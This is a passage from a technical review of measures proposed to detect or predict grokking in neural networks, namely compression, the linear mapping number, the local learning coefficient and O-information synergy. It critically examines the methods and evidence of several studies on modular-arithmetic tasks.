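Weight decay limits the range of the weights. To limit their precision, training adds random noise to every weight each time the network computes an output, then applies the resulting update to the clean weights. The network therefore can't rely on details finer than the noise. The third penalty adds the spectral entropy of the weight matrices to the loss. Spectral entropy is the logarithm of effective rank, so penalizing it pushes each matrix to use fewer directions.

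Networks trained with all three penalties grokked, and they had the lowest effective ranks and smallest files in the study. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Grokking with this regularizer is weak evidence for that claim, because the regularizer includes a standard level of weight decay, which can produce grokking on these tasks by itself. The smaller files are unsurprising because the compressor saves space by rounding weights and dropping directions, and the noise and entropy penalties train the network to tolerate both.

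Other experiments suggest that the effect of a complexity penalty depends on the task and the network. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studied problems whose solutions are sparse or low-rank. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not produce grokking, but penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank solutions did. Mehendale and Chopra, however, found that penalizing the sum of the singular values delayed grokking in a perceptron whose solution needs nearly all its directions. Reducing complexity seems to help when the penalty favours the kind of simplicity the solution has, which is usually unknown in advance.

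### Counting linear mappings

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measured the complexity of the function the network computes instead of using file compression. Their measure, the linear mapping number, is roughly the number of linear rules needed to reproduce the network's outputs. It extends the count of linear regions in ReLU networks to networks with smooth activation functions.

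To compute the linear mapping number, they take two inputs and record the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. If an output changes linearly along this path, the two inputs can share a linear rule. They measure linearity with r², the squared correlation between an output and the position along the path, averaged over all outputs. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a symmetric parabola. Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a matrix of similarities, and the linear mapping number is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of the matrix's normalized eigenvalues.

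For two inputs, the linear mapping number is 1 if their similarity is 1, and 2 if their similarity is 0. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, which are 75% and 25% of their sum. The entropy of these shares is 0.81 bits, so the linear mapping number is 1.75. If the inputs fall into c equal groups that are perfectly linear within each group and completely non-linear between groups, the number is c.

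Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when training accuracy reached 100% until test accuracy did. On addition, this was from around step 200 to around step 7,600.

During this period, the linear mapping number had a nearly linear relation to test loss, while the weight norm's relation to test loss was curved and more complicated. The linear mapping number also avoids an obvious flaw of the norm, which grows with the size of the weights even in a network with no non-linear steps. The linear mapping number of such a network is always 1.

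Because the measure is linearly related to test loss, it also gives little extra warning to anyone who can compute test loss. It could be more useful when test labels are unavailable, since it requires only inputs. But that would require knowing in advance how the measure relates to test loss on a new task. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the experiments included no runs that memorized without generalizing.

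The result depends on where in the network the measurement starts. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measured from the first hidden layer to the output. On addition, measurements starting from the embedding or the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization and did not reflect the later progress. It is not obvious which layer to start from in a deeper network.

The linear mapping number can also rise after a network generalizes. On XOR, it rose from about 15 to 20 before falling again. Each of the five digits has four possible input pairs, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same answer, so a network can use either three or four mappings per digit. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network temporarily switched from three to four, which would match the totals of 15 and 20, but they did not check this by examining the network's internals.

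Another drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs. The 961 inputs for addition modulo 31 form about 461,000 pairs, and using all of them to compute the measure once takes 9.7 million evaluations of the network. With modulus 113, it would take 1.7 billion evaluations, and it would also require finding the eigenvalues of a matrix with 163 million entries. Sampling a few hundred inputs would make this practical, but the linear mapping number could then be no higher than the number of inputs sampled.

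## What does the local learning coefficient show during grokking?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room there is to change a network's weights while still fitting the training data about as well. Rounding the weights to shrink a network's file works only if there is enough of this room. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same outputs, such as neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and a practical way to estimate it. Other researchers have since tracked this estimate during grokking.

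### The volume of nearby good weights

Suppose the weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the LLC. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more of the nearby weights remain almost as good.

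For the loss x² + y², the weights with loss within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. A bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ can serve as an effective number of weights.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the loss x²y² as a test case. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross instead of a single point. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which gives a learning coefficient of λ = 1/2 and a multiplicity of m = 2.

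| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross shrinks by a factor of only six or seven. The square root alone would shrink the cross by a factor of ten, and the logarithm slows the shrinking further.

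When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the description of the weights, which links the LLC to description length. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables does not change the LLC, so unlike the weight norm, it does not depend on how a ReLU network spreads its weights across layers. The proof relies on the limit of small ε, so the volume at a particular tolerance can still change.

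### Why the theory favours a lower coefficient

A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It spreads its belief over all of them according to how well they fit the data. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's share of that belief, up to a constant, and for n training examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average training loss at the region's minimum. A region with lower free energy gets more of the belief. If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ wins, by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ.

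Training on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53 uses about 1,124 examples, and the natural logarithm of that number is 7.02. If a memorizing solution had a λ 10 higher than a generalizing one, the generalizing region would have about 10³⁰ times as much posterior probability at equal loss. It would still be favoured if its average loss were up to 0.06 higher.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing region with a high local learning coefficient to a generalizing region with a lower one. They distinguish which region is preferred under the theory from when training reaches it. The theory's formula describes what happens as the number of training examples grows, but that number stays fixed while a network groks, and ordinary training only loosely resembles Bayesian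 learning. Knowing both coefficients exactly would therefore not give the training step at which grokking begins.

### Estimating it by shaking the weights

The volume is impossible to compute exactly for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they disturb the weights:

1. Start from the network's current weights w* and record the training loss L(w*).
2. Take many small steps of the form Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise, where η sets the step size and is also the variance of the noise. The gradient term pushes the weights toward lower loss, and the γ term pulls them back toward w*.
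3. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Compute λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − L(w*)).

β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β keeps the samples closer to low-loss weights. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/ln n. For the loss x² + y², ignoring the pull-back, the samples of each weight follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then 1/(nβ), which gives an estimate of 1, the correct value. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

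The estimate is less exact for x²y². Cai calculated that with nβ = 10,000 and a weak pull-back, even a perfect sampler would return about 0.43 instead of 0.5, because the logarithm's effect shrinks slowly as nβ grows. Errors in the starting loss matter much more, since at the same nβ an error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 10. When Cai used the lowest noisy loss along the path as the baseline, the estimate was about 11.

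The sampler also needs tuning. If the steps are too small or too few, the weights don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the sampler becomes unstable. A weak pull-back can let the weights move into a region with lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. A strong one can hide the effect of the loss's shape. Lau and colleagues got accurate results for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers with adaptive step sizes do better on the same type of network.

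For most other networks, there is no true value to check the estimate against. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network with different step sizes and pull-back strengths, and the results differed by orders of magnitude. They therefore compared only estimates made with the same settings. This is sensible, but settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another, because the shape of the loss changes during training.

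Cullen and colleagues also ran their sampler only briefly, using three chains of 700 steps per checkpoint. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 of each. With Cullen and colleagues' step size of 0.0001 and pull-back strength of 5, the update rule above needs about 4,000 steps to settle along a direction that the loss barely constrains, so their estimates probably count such directions only in part. They also set nβ to 30, while the theoretical rule gives 160 for their training set, so their samples spread more widely than they would have at the theoretical value.

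### Memorizing and generalizing networks

The first results on modular addition were encouraging. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports that Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) found that the estimated local learning coefficient grows linearly with p in networks that generalize on arithmetic modulo p. In networks that memorized a random table of answers, it grew roughly with p², at least for p up to about 25.

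This difference makes sense because the number of entries in the table grows with p² and a network has to store each random answer separately. But the networks being compared were trained on different tasks. A network halfway through learning addition may have memorized its training pairs and also partly learned the rule, so its LLC needn't match that of a network trained on random answers.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training. Their estimate closely followed the test loss, even though they computed it from training data alone. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell, but one reader couldn't find a point in the LLC curve that marked the start of generalization. The estimate did begin to climb more steeply, but the falling training loss could explain that as well as generalization could.

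The objection has some merit because those networks generalized early, while the training loss was still changing. The LLC estimate subtracts the current training loss from the average loss nearby, so it can rise only because the network fits its data better. The compressed file sizes that DeMoss and colleagues use have a similar problem during memorization.

A more basic difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a minimum, and a network early in training is not at one. If the loss slopes downhill from the current weights, the samples drift down and the estimate becomes negative. Panickssery and Vaintrob reduced this problem by keeping the sampler from moving along the gradient at the starting point. This made the curves more consistent, but their values were still not true learning coefficients.

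Cai shows how badly the baseline can matter away from a minimum. Five ordinary networks learned MNIST for 100 passes through the data (epochs). Cai used the same samples to compute the estimate with three different baseline losses:

| Epoch | Test loss | Current loss as baseline | Lowest loss on the path | Lowest loss at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
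| 40 | 0.094 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

The estimate rises throughout with the usual baseline, the current loss, but falls with the other two. Someone could therefore report either a rise or a fall in complexity from the same samples.

Cai's own method uses the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline, and corrects it for the noise from measuring the loss on small batches. This measure fell until around epoch 40 and then rose by 28 to 39%, although the test loss was lower at epoch 40 than at epoch 1 and lower again at epoch 100. Cai tested the method only on networks that do not grok, so a turning point in an LLC-like curve is not specific to grokking. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also avoids the problem, by measuring the volume of weights that leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged, which makes sense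 far from a minimum too.

These problems are smaller on a long plateau, where the training loss is near its minimum and the gradient is small. A fall in the estimate late in the plateau is much harder to attribute to changes in the training loss.

### A peak before the rise in accuracy

Cullen and colleagues observed such a fall. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Each hidden neuron squares its input, which makes the network easier to analyse than a transformer. Training minimized squared error with a very weak weight decay of 0.00001.

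Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The average LLC rose to a peak while test accuracy was still poor, then declined as test accuracy climbed sharply. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, then levelled off too. The LLC curve looked much like the test loss curve. Cullen and colleagues found similar patterns with other moduli, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

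The trace of the Hessian adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a large trace means that a small random change to the weights raises the loss a lot on average. The trace and the local learning coefficient (LLC) stayed closely aligned until the end of grokking, and both peaked before test accuracy rose. After grokking ended, the LLC continued to fall, but the trace began to rise.

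Some of that agreement probably comes from the estimator. Suppose that the loss in one direction is ½hx², where h is the curvature. At equilibrium, that direction adds

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. With Cullen and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.028, and doubling the curvature almost doubles the contribution. A direction with a curvature of 10 adds 0.492, and doubling the curvature raises this only to 0.496. The estimate therefore behaves like a multiple of the trace in weakly curved directions, but each strongly curved direction counts for at most one half.

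This would also explain the later divergence. If the directions the network relies on became sharper while the rest became flatter, the trace could rise as the LLC fell. Cullen and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way and attribute the flattening to continued training under weight decay. Confirming this would require measuring the curvatures separately, because the trace gives only their sum.

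The divergence comes too late to help anticipate grokking. In the period when a prediction would be useful, the LLC gave no visible advantage over the trace.

### Do the formulas predict a fall?

Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for the LLC before and after grokking. For the memorizing stage, they assume that the first layer stays fixed at its random starting weights and only the output layer learns. With modulus p and K neurons, the LLC then lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For the stage after grokking, they let both layers vary and assume that all K neurons do different things, which gives an LLC of ½K(3p − 1).

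With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values are:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, all neurons distinct | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The generalizing value, ½K(3p − 1), is about three times the upper bound for memorizing, ½pK, so the formulas put the two stages in the opposite order from the one the paper proposes. This is true for every width K.

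The late-stage formula gives such a high value because it assumes almost no redundancy. It starts with half the network's 162,816 weights, or 81,408, and subtracts only one half per neuron, because scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down leaves the outputs unchanged.

An LLC of 80,896 is higher than the task allows. At a smooth, exact fit under squared error, the LLC is half the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the outputs. There are 53 outputs for each of the 2,809 input pairs, so the LLC can be at most about 74,400. The sampler uses only the 1,124 training pairs, which lowers the limit to about 29,800. The formula doesn't account for these limits because it counts two networks as different if their outputs differ on any numerical input, including inputs that never occur in modular addition.

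Cullen and colleagues call their late-stage formula a generic reference value and warn that trained networks may have a lower LLC. In a remark, they replace K in the formula with the number of effective neurons, those that make distinct, non-zero contributions. Each effective neuron adds 79 to the LLC when p is 53. The generalizing network's LLC would be below the upper memorizing value only if at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons were effective, and below the lower value only if at most 35 were.

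The higher threshold, 27,136 at this width, is the relevant one. With squared inputs, random neurons can produce patterns that span all 2,809 pairs, so the paper's theorem about frozen features gives this value. About two-thirds of the generalizing network's neurons must therefore be redundant. This is possible, but Cullen and colleagues do not count the effective neurons. They also found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, and concluded that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare neurons. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the final LLC grew more slowly than the size of the network.

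Comparing a frozen-layer value with a full-network value is also questionable, because only the 54,272 output weights can vary in the frozen-layer model, while all 162,816 weights can vary in the full network. Unfreezing the first layer at the same smooth solution can only add ways to change the outputs, so the frozen value is best read as a lower limit for the full memorizing network. Also, 1,024 frozen neurons can't generally fit 1,124 training pairs exactly, so a network that fits them exactly must have changed its first layer.

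If we compare full networks on the training pairs alone, an exact memorizing solution would have an LLC between 27,136 and about 29,800. A generalizing solution with fewer than 343 effective neurons would have a lower LLC, which fits the proposed explanation. The formulas therefore show only that the LLC could fall during grokking. The absolute size of the estimates can't settle whether it does, because they depend heavily on the sampler's settings. The main evidence for a fall is still the measured curve.

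### Runs where the theory fits less well

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy could explain how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, again on 40% of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. For these, he estimated the LLC before and after the transition and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay.

The idea comes from chemistry, where the Arrhenius equation relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. Lakkapragada found a downward-sloping relation with a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in delay. He considers this consistent with his hypothesis, but the printed formula, with the usual positive temperature constant, predicts an upward slope.

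A weak fit is unsurprising, because the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier, and the difference in energy between the start and the end is a poor guide to that height. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. Even with a good fit, the relation could not have forecast grokking, since it uses the LLC after grokking.

Lakkapragada also briefly describes a case in which the memorizing network had the lower LLC. When fitting a sine-like curve, a wide ReLU network memorized the examples, while a linear model built from sine and cosine waves generalized. He attributes the wide network's lower LLC to its high redundancy, even though the linear model was much smaller. He did not publish the data, and the task was not modular addition.

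It is nonetheless compatible with the theory, because the LLC describes how easily a particular model can represent a solution. Lau and colleagues give an artificial example with a single weight w and output w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table only 1/16, because the loss is extremely flat around w = 0, where the model outputs the lookup table. Comparing the LLCs of two architectures can therefore be misleading. Following one network through training avoids that problem, but even then a low LLC doesn't by itself identify a solution that generalizes.

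### Could the peak serve as a warning?

Cullen and colleagues report that the LLC peaks before test accuracy rises, so the peak could in principle have a positive lead time. They do not give that lead in training steps, and their curves are averages over 100 seeds. If networks grok at different times, the average LLC can peak before the average accuracy rises even if the order is reversed in some runs. Measuring the lead time therefore requires knowing when the peak and the onset of grokking occur in each run.

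The LLC's resemblance to the test loss suggests that its peak could sometimes come long before accuracy is nearly perfect. In the division run of Power and colleagues, test loss began to fall long before accuracy reached that level, but nobody has estimated the LLC in that run. If the two peaks coincided, anyone with test labels could get the same warning from the loss with far less computation, so the LLC would be most useful where there are no test labels.

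The height of the peak might also be informative. Cullen and colleagues found that higher learning rates lowered the peak and reduced the average gap between training and test accuracy over the run. But a higher learning rate can speed up training directly, so this does not show that a network with a lower peak will grok sooner than another trained in the same way.

As with compressed file size, an alarm could detect the peak only after the estimate had fallen by some percentage. That percentage would have to exceed the sampling noise from using only three short chains per checkpoint. Cullen and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs for 100,000 epochs. Estimating the LLC at each one would take 2.1 million sampling steps, compared with about 900,000 steps to train the network. Checking less often would save computation but date the peak less precisely.

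In language models, researchers have so far used the LLC mainly to study stages of learning in recorded training runs. According to Cullen and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) matched changes in the LLC of small language models to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the measure to individual parts of a two-layer transformer. Dividing a finished run into stages is easier than detecting a new stage during training, because the whole LLC curve is available.

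The most important missing evidence is how the LLC behaves in networks that memorize but never generalize. Lakkapragada's 332 runs that did not grok could have helped show this, but he computed the LLC only for the runs that grokked.

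## Does the way neurons share information change before generalization?

The measures so far mostly describe the weights, or how the loss responds when the weights change. Another approach is to look at how each neuron's output varies across training examples, and measure how much it helps predict the outputs of other neurons. Several neurons may carry the same information, or they may carry information that can be recovered only by reading them together. One group of researchers has argued that the balance between these two kinds of information shifts before a network generalizes.

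### Redundancy and synergy

The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information of two variables, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), is the average number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. It is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for two copies of the same flip and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for two independent flips.

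Mutual information between pairs of variables can miss a relationship among three. Suppose we flip two fair coins and set a third variable to 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero, but any two together determine the third. This kind of relationship is called synergy. Three copies of one coin flip are an example of redundancy, because each copy contains all the information in the other two.

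Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced a single number, the O-information, for the balance between the two. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ)].

A positive value means that redundancy dominates and a negative value means that synergy does. For the two examples, in bits:

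| System | H(all) | Each H(Xⱼ) | Each H(all except Xⱼ) | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 |
| Two coins and their exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 |

Modular addition is a synergistic task. If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 96, their sum modulo 97 is independent of either number alone but determined by the two together. The O-information of the three is −log₂ 97, or about −6.6 bits, the lowest possible for three variables with 97 values each. This does not imply that the neurons of a network that has learned the task must also be synergistic.

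The O-information measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. If we treat the three copies and the exclusive-or system as independent parts of one system, its six variables have an O-information of zero, the same as six unrelated coins.

### From 250 neurons to two curves

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, followed this balance through training. Their network was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 250 neurons, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with five random seeds per experiment. They computed synergy and redundancy as follows:

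1. Record the output of every hidden neuron for every example.
2. Group neurons with similar outputs into 10 clusters and treat each cluster as one variable.
3. Estimate the entropies with a Gaussian copula. This method replaces each variable's values by their ranks, maps the ranks onto a bell curve, and then calculates the entropies as if the variables were jointly normal.
4. Compute the O-information of every subset of two or more clusters. There are 1,013 of these, including 45 pairs, for which it is always zero.
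5. Take the lowest value as the network's synergy, with its sign reversed, and the highest as its redundancy. Rescale both to lie between 0 and 1.

Synergy and redundancy can rise at the same time because the two values can come from different subsets. A single O-information value for the whole layer could not show this. The rescaling hides how large the changes are in bits.

The third step limits what the method can detect. Once the variables are treated as jointly normal, the result depends only on the correlations between pairs of clusters. For three clusters with correlation matrix R, it is

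Ω = ½ log₂ [det R / ((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))].

If all three correlations are 0.6, this gives +0.21 bits. If the first two clusters are uncorrelated but each correlates at 0.6 with the third, it gives −0.27 bits. The method can therefore detect synergy when one cluster behaves roughly like the sum of others. But it would give about zero for a, b and (a + b) mod 97, because their pairwise correlations are all zero, and so would miss the 6.6 bits of synergy in the task itself. Clauw and colleagues hypothesize that grokking arises from collective interactions that pairwise measures cannot quantify, but their estimator is poorly suited to detecting such interactions.

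The clustering also affects the result, because merging similar neurons removes much of the redundancy before anyone measures it. If the clusters are recomputed during training, a jump in synergy may reflect a new grouping of the neurons. Fixed clusters avoid this, but may stop describing the network well as it changes. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may not capture the structure of the features, and suggest trying other clustering methods.

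Small samples can also produce synergy where there is none. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated three independent variables, each sorted into 50 bins. With 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, although the true value is zero and the lowest possible is −5.64. The samples were far too few to cover the 125,000 combinations of bins. This is probably a minor problem for Clauw and colleagues, who used a Gaussian estimate instead of bins. That estimate needs only the correlations, and the roughly 3,760 training pairs are enough to measure those fairly precisely.

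### The phases and the rise in test accuracy

With a weight decay of 0.1, Clauw and colleagues divide training into five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | No change described |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls | Test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | No change described |
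| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

They interpret emergence as the network's first attempt to combine features into a general solution, and divergence as the failure of that attempt. They suggest that in the decoupling phase, the network has found a solution and is removing unnecessary interactions.

With a weight decay of 2, the divergence and delayed emergence phases disappeared. Synergy rose to a higher peak, decoupling followed immediately, and synergy and redundancy changed little after the test loss settled. A network with no weight decay, a fixed weight norm and starting weights scaled up by a factor of 8 also went straight to the emergence phase, but its redundancy dropped first and synergy rose later.

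On this account, synergy rises before test accuracy does and falls as test accuracy rises, so it might be a leading indicator. However, Clauw and colleagues read the phases off the curves and give no rule for where one ends and the next begins. They also don't report how many steps separate the rise in synergy from the rise in test accuracy. The first rise in synergy coincides with a peak in the test loss, so anyone with test labels would see a change at about the same time.

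### Does an early peak in synergy predict grokking?

Clauw and colleagues propose a simpler signal, which is a small peak in synergy early in training. They compared runs that grokked with runs that did not:

| What varied | Peak, then grokking | No grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1 and 2 | 10 and 50 |
| Scale of the starting weights | 8 | 1 and 50 |

In the failed runs, synergy was lower or dropped rapidly and never recovered. (The text gives the largest scale as 5 in one place, but the figures use 50. It also gives the lowest weight decay once as 0.01.)

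This compares only a few training settings, so it can't show that the peak predicts anything the settings don't. Someone who knew only that the weight decay was 50 would have made the same prediction. Xu's controls without weight decay had the same weakness. A better comparison would use a single setting at which some seeds grok and others don't.

The failed runs may not be suitable negative controls either. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.03, and its usual version multiplies each weight at every step by one minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. That factor is 0.997 for a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.94 for 2, but 0.7 for 10. For 50 it is −0.5, so each step halves every weight and reverses its sign before adding the update. A network probably couldn't learn much under those conditions. A network that can't memorize its training pairs can't be used to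 test for false alarms during a plateau, and its low synergy may mean only that it has learned very little.

Clauw and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as a peak or as early, and they report no false-alarm rate. The peak also couldn't be used to predict when a network will grok, since generalization follows it directly at a weight decay of 2 but only after two further phases at 0.1. They say that the peaks "might be indicative of grokking" and that confirming this would take more models and statistical tests.

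### Training the synergistic neurons alone

To test whether the synergistic neurons matter for generalization, Clauw and colleagues picked the subset with the highest synergy during the emergence phase, set all other neurons to zero, and trained the remaining network. They also trained the inverse network, which contains only the neurons outside that subset.

With a weight decay of 2, the synergistic sub-network grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With the enlarged starting weights, it took about as long as the full network. With a weight decay of 0.1, a sub-network of neurons chosen during the delayed emergence phase performed about as well as the full network but improved less suddenly.

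They call these findings preliminary because, in the networks that went straight to the emergence phase, the inverse networks did not do much worse. This suggests that the selected neurons are not essential, since the remaining ones can learn the task almost as well. The sub-networks also kept training after they were selected, so their performance may partly reflect later learning. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would show whether choosing neurons by their synergy helps, or whether any smaller network learns faster here.

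### Does synergy rise or fall at the jump?

Fernando Rosas, who helped introduce the O-information, later conjectured with Riedl that, in grokking, redundancy dominates while the network memorizes and the balance shifts abruptly to synergy when test accuracy jumps (*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas, 2026). They reason that redundant information gives the optimizer a useful signal right away, while a synergistic solution gives almost none until several weights are set correctly together. The sparse parity task of Barak and colleagues, which extends exclusive-or to more inputs, requires a synergistic solution.

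They would consider the conjecture confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalizing that change delays the jump. They would consider it falsified if the O-information drifts smoothly along with training accuracy. Even if the conjecture is confirmed, the change would coincide with the jump rather than precede it.

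Riedl and Rosas cite the 2024 experiment as partial support for the conjecture. There was a shift from redundancy to synergy in that experiment, but it came before test accuracy rose. While accuracy was rising, synergy fell and redundancy increased, the reverse of what the conjecture predicts. The experiment is not strictly comparable to the proposed test, because Clauw and colleagues reported the most extreme subsets of clusters and the test uses the whole hidden layer. Computing the O-information of all ten clusters together would be an easy first check.

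Riedl and Rosas also argue that a system shows emergence only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that they don't carry separately. The O-information among neurons does not involve the correct answer, so high synergy could be irrelevant to the task. Partial information decomposition includes a target and separates the information about it into unique, redundant and synergistic components. But the number of components grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, and *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to define them. A full decomposition would still be feasible for groups of three clusters.

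Riedl and Rosas recommend that anyone who uses the O-information instead compare it with a random baseline of the same size and report the total strength of the dependence next to it. Without the total strength, a drop in the O-information could mean more synergy or just less redundancy.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment on modular addition. The closest follow-up is *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* by Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), which shares an author with the original. They trained tensor networks, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort images into three classes, and computed the O-information of the three class scores. On pictures of clothing, the O-information jumped from negative to positive around the eighth or ninth training sweep, as accuracy improved. On satellite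 images, where the model overfitted, it rose around sweep 46 but stayed negative.

The final sign therefore separated the two models, but it appeared only at the transition. Pomarico and colleagues also saw a moderate peak one sweep before the jump, but it occurred in both models, so using it to predict generalization would have given a false alarm for the one that overfitted. It is also doubtful that the clothing model grokked, since its training accuracy levelled off near 70% and it never fitted its training data.

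Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a related measure on a network that predicts the next step of a time series. They compressed the network's state to three numbers, measured how well these predict their own future, and subtracted the sum of what each neuron predicts about that future separately. The difference fell early in training and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. They identify the turning point with grokking. It came before a similar turn in another information measure, but they do not report a lead time over a rise in test accuracy. Redundancy complicates this measure as well, because information that many neurons share is subtracted once for each of them, so the later rise could partly reflect less duplication among neurons.

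### Comparing examples instead of neurons

Tan and Huang had found the timing of the weight norm unsatisfactory, and they proposed measures that avoid estimating probabilities. They scale the network's output for each training example to length 1 and put the dot products of all pairs of examples in a matrix. The matrix entropy is the entropy of this matrix's normalized eigenvalues. For two examples, it is 0 if the outputs point the same way and ln 2 if they are perpendicular. Because matrix entropy is the logarithm of an effective rank, it is closer to the activation entropy of Truong and colleagues than to synergy among neurons.

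A matching formula gives the mutual information between the first layer and the output. It adds the two layers' matrix entropies and subtracts the entropy of the matrix made by multiplying the two layers' matrices entry by entry.

Tan and Huang computed both quantities after adding random noise to the training inputs. On addition modulo 113 and on MNIST, both changed sharply while test accuracy was rising quickly. They consider these quantities an improvement on the weight norm, which is true for recognizing generalization without test labels but not for predicting it.

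To predict grokking, they compared each quantity with and without the noise, using only the period before training accuracy reached 100%. They hypothesize that a network will grok if this difference is very small or drops sharply during that period. They prove that the difference must be small if noise barely affects the network's internal signals and outputs, but a network that doesn't respond to its inputs would also meet that condition. They give no threshold for "very small" or "sharply", and both of the tasks they tested ended in grokking, so the experiments could not have shown the hypothesis to be wrong.

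## Do the linear regions around the data thin out as a network generalizes?

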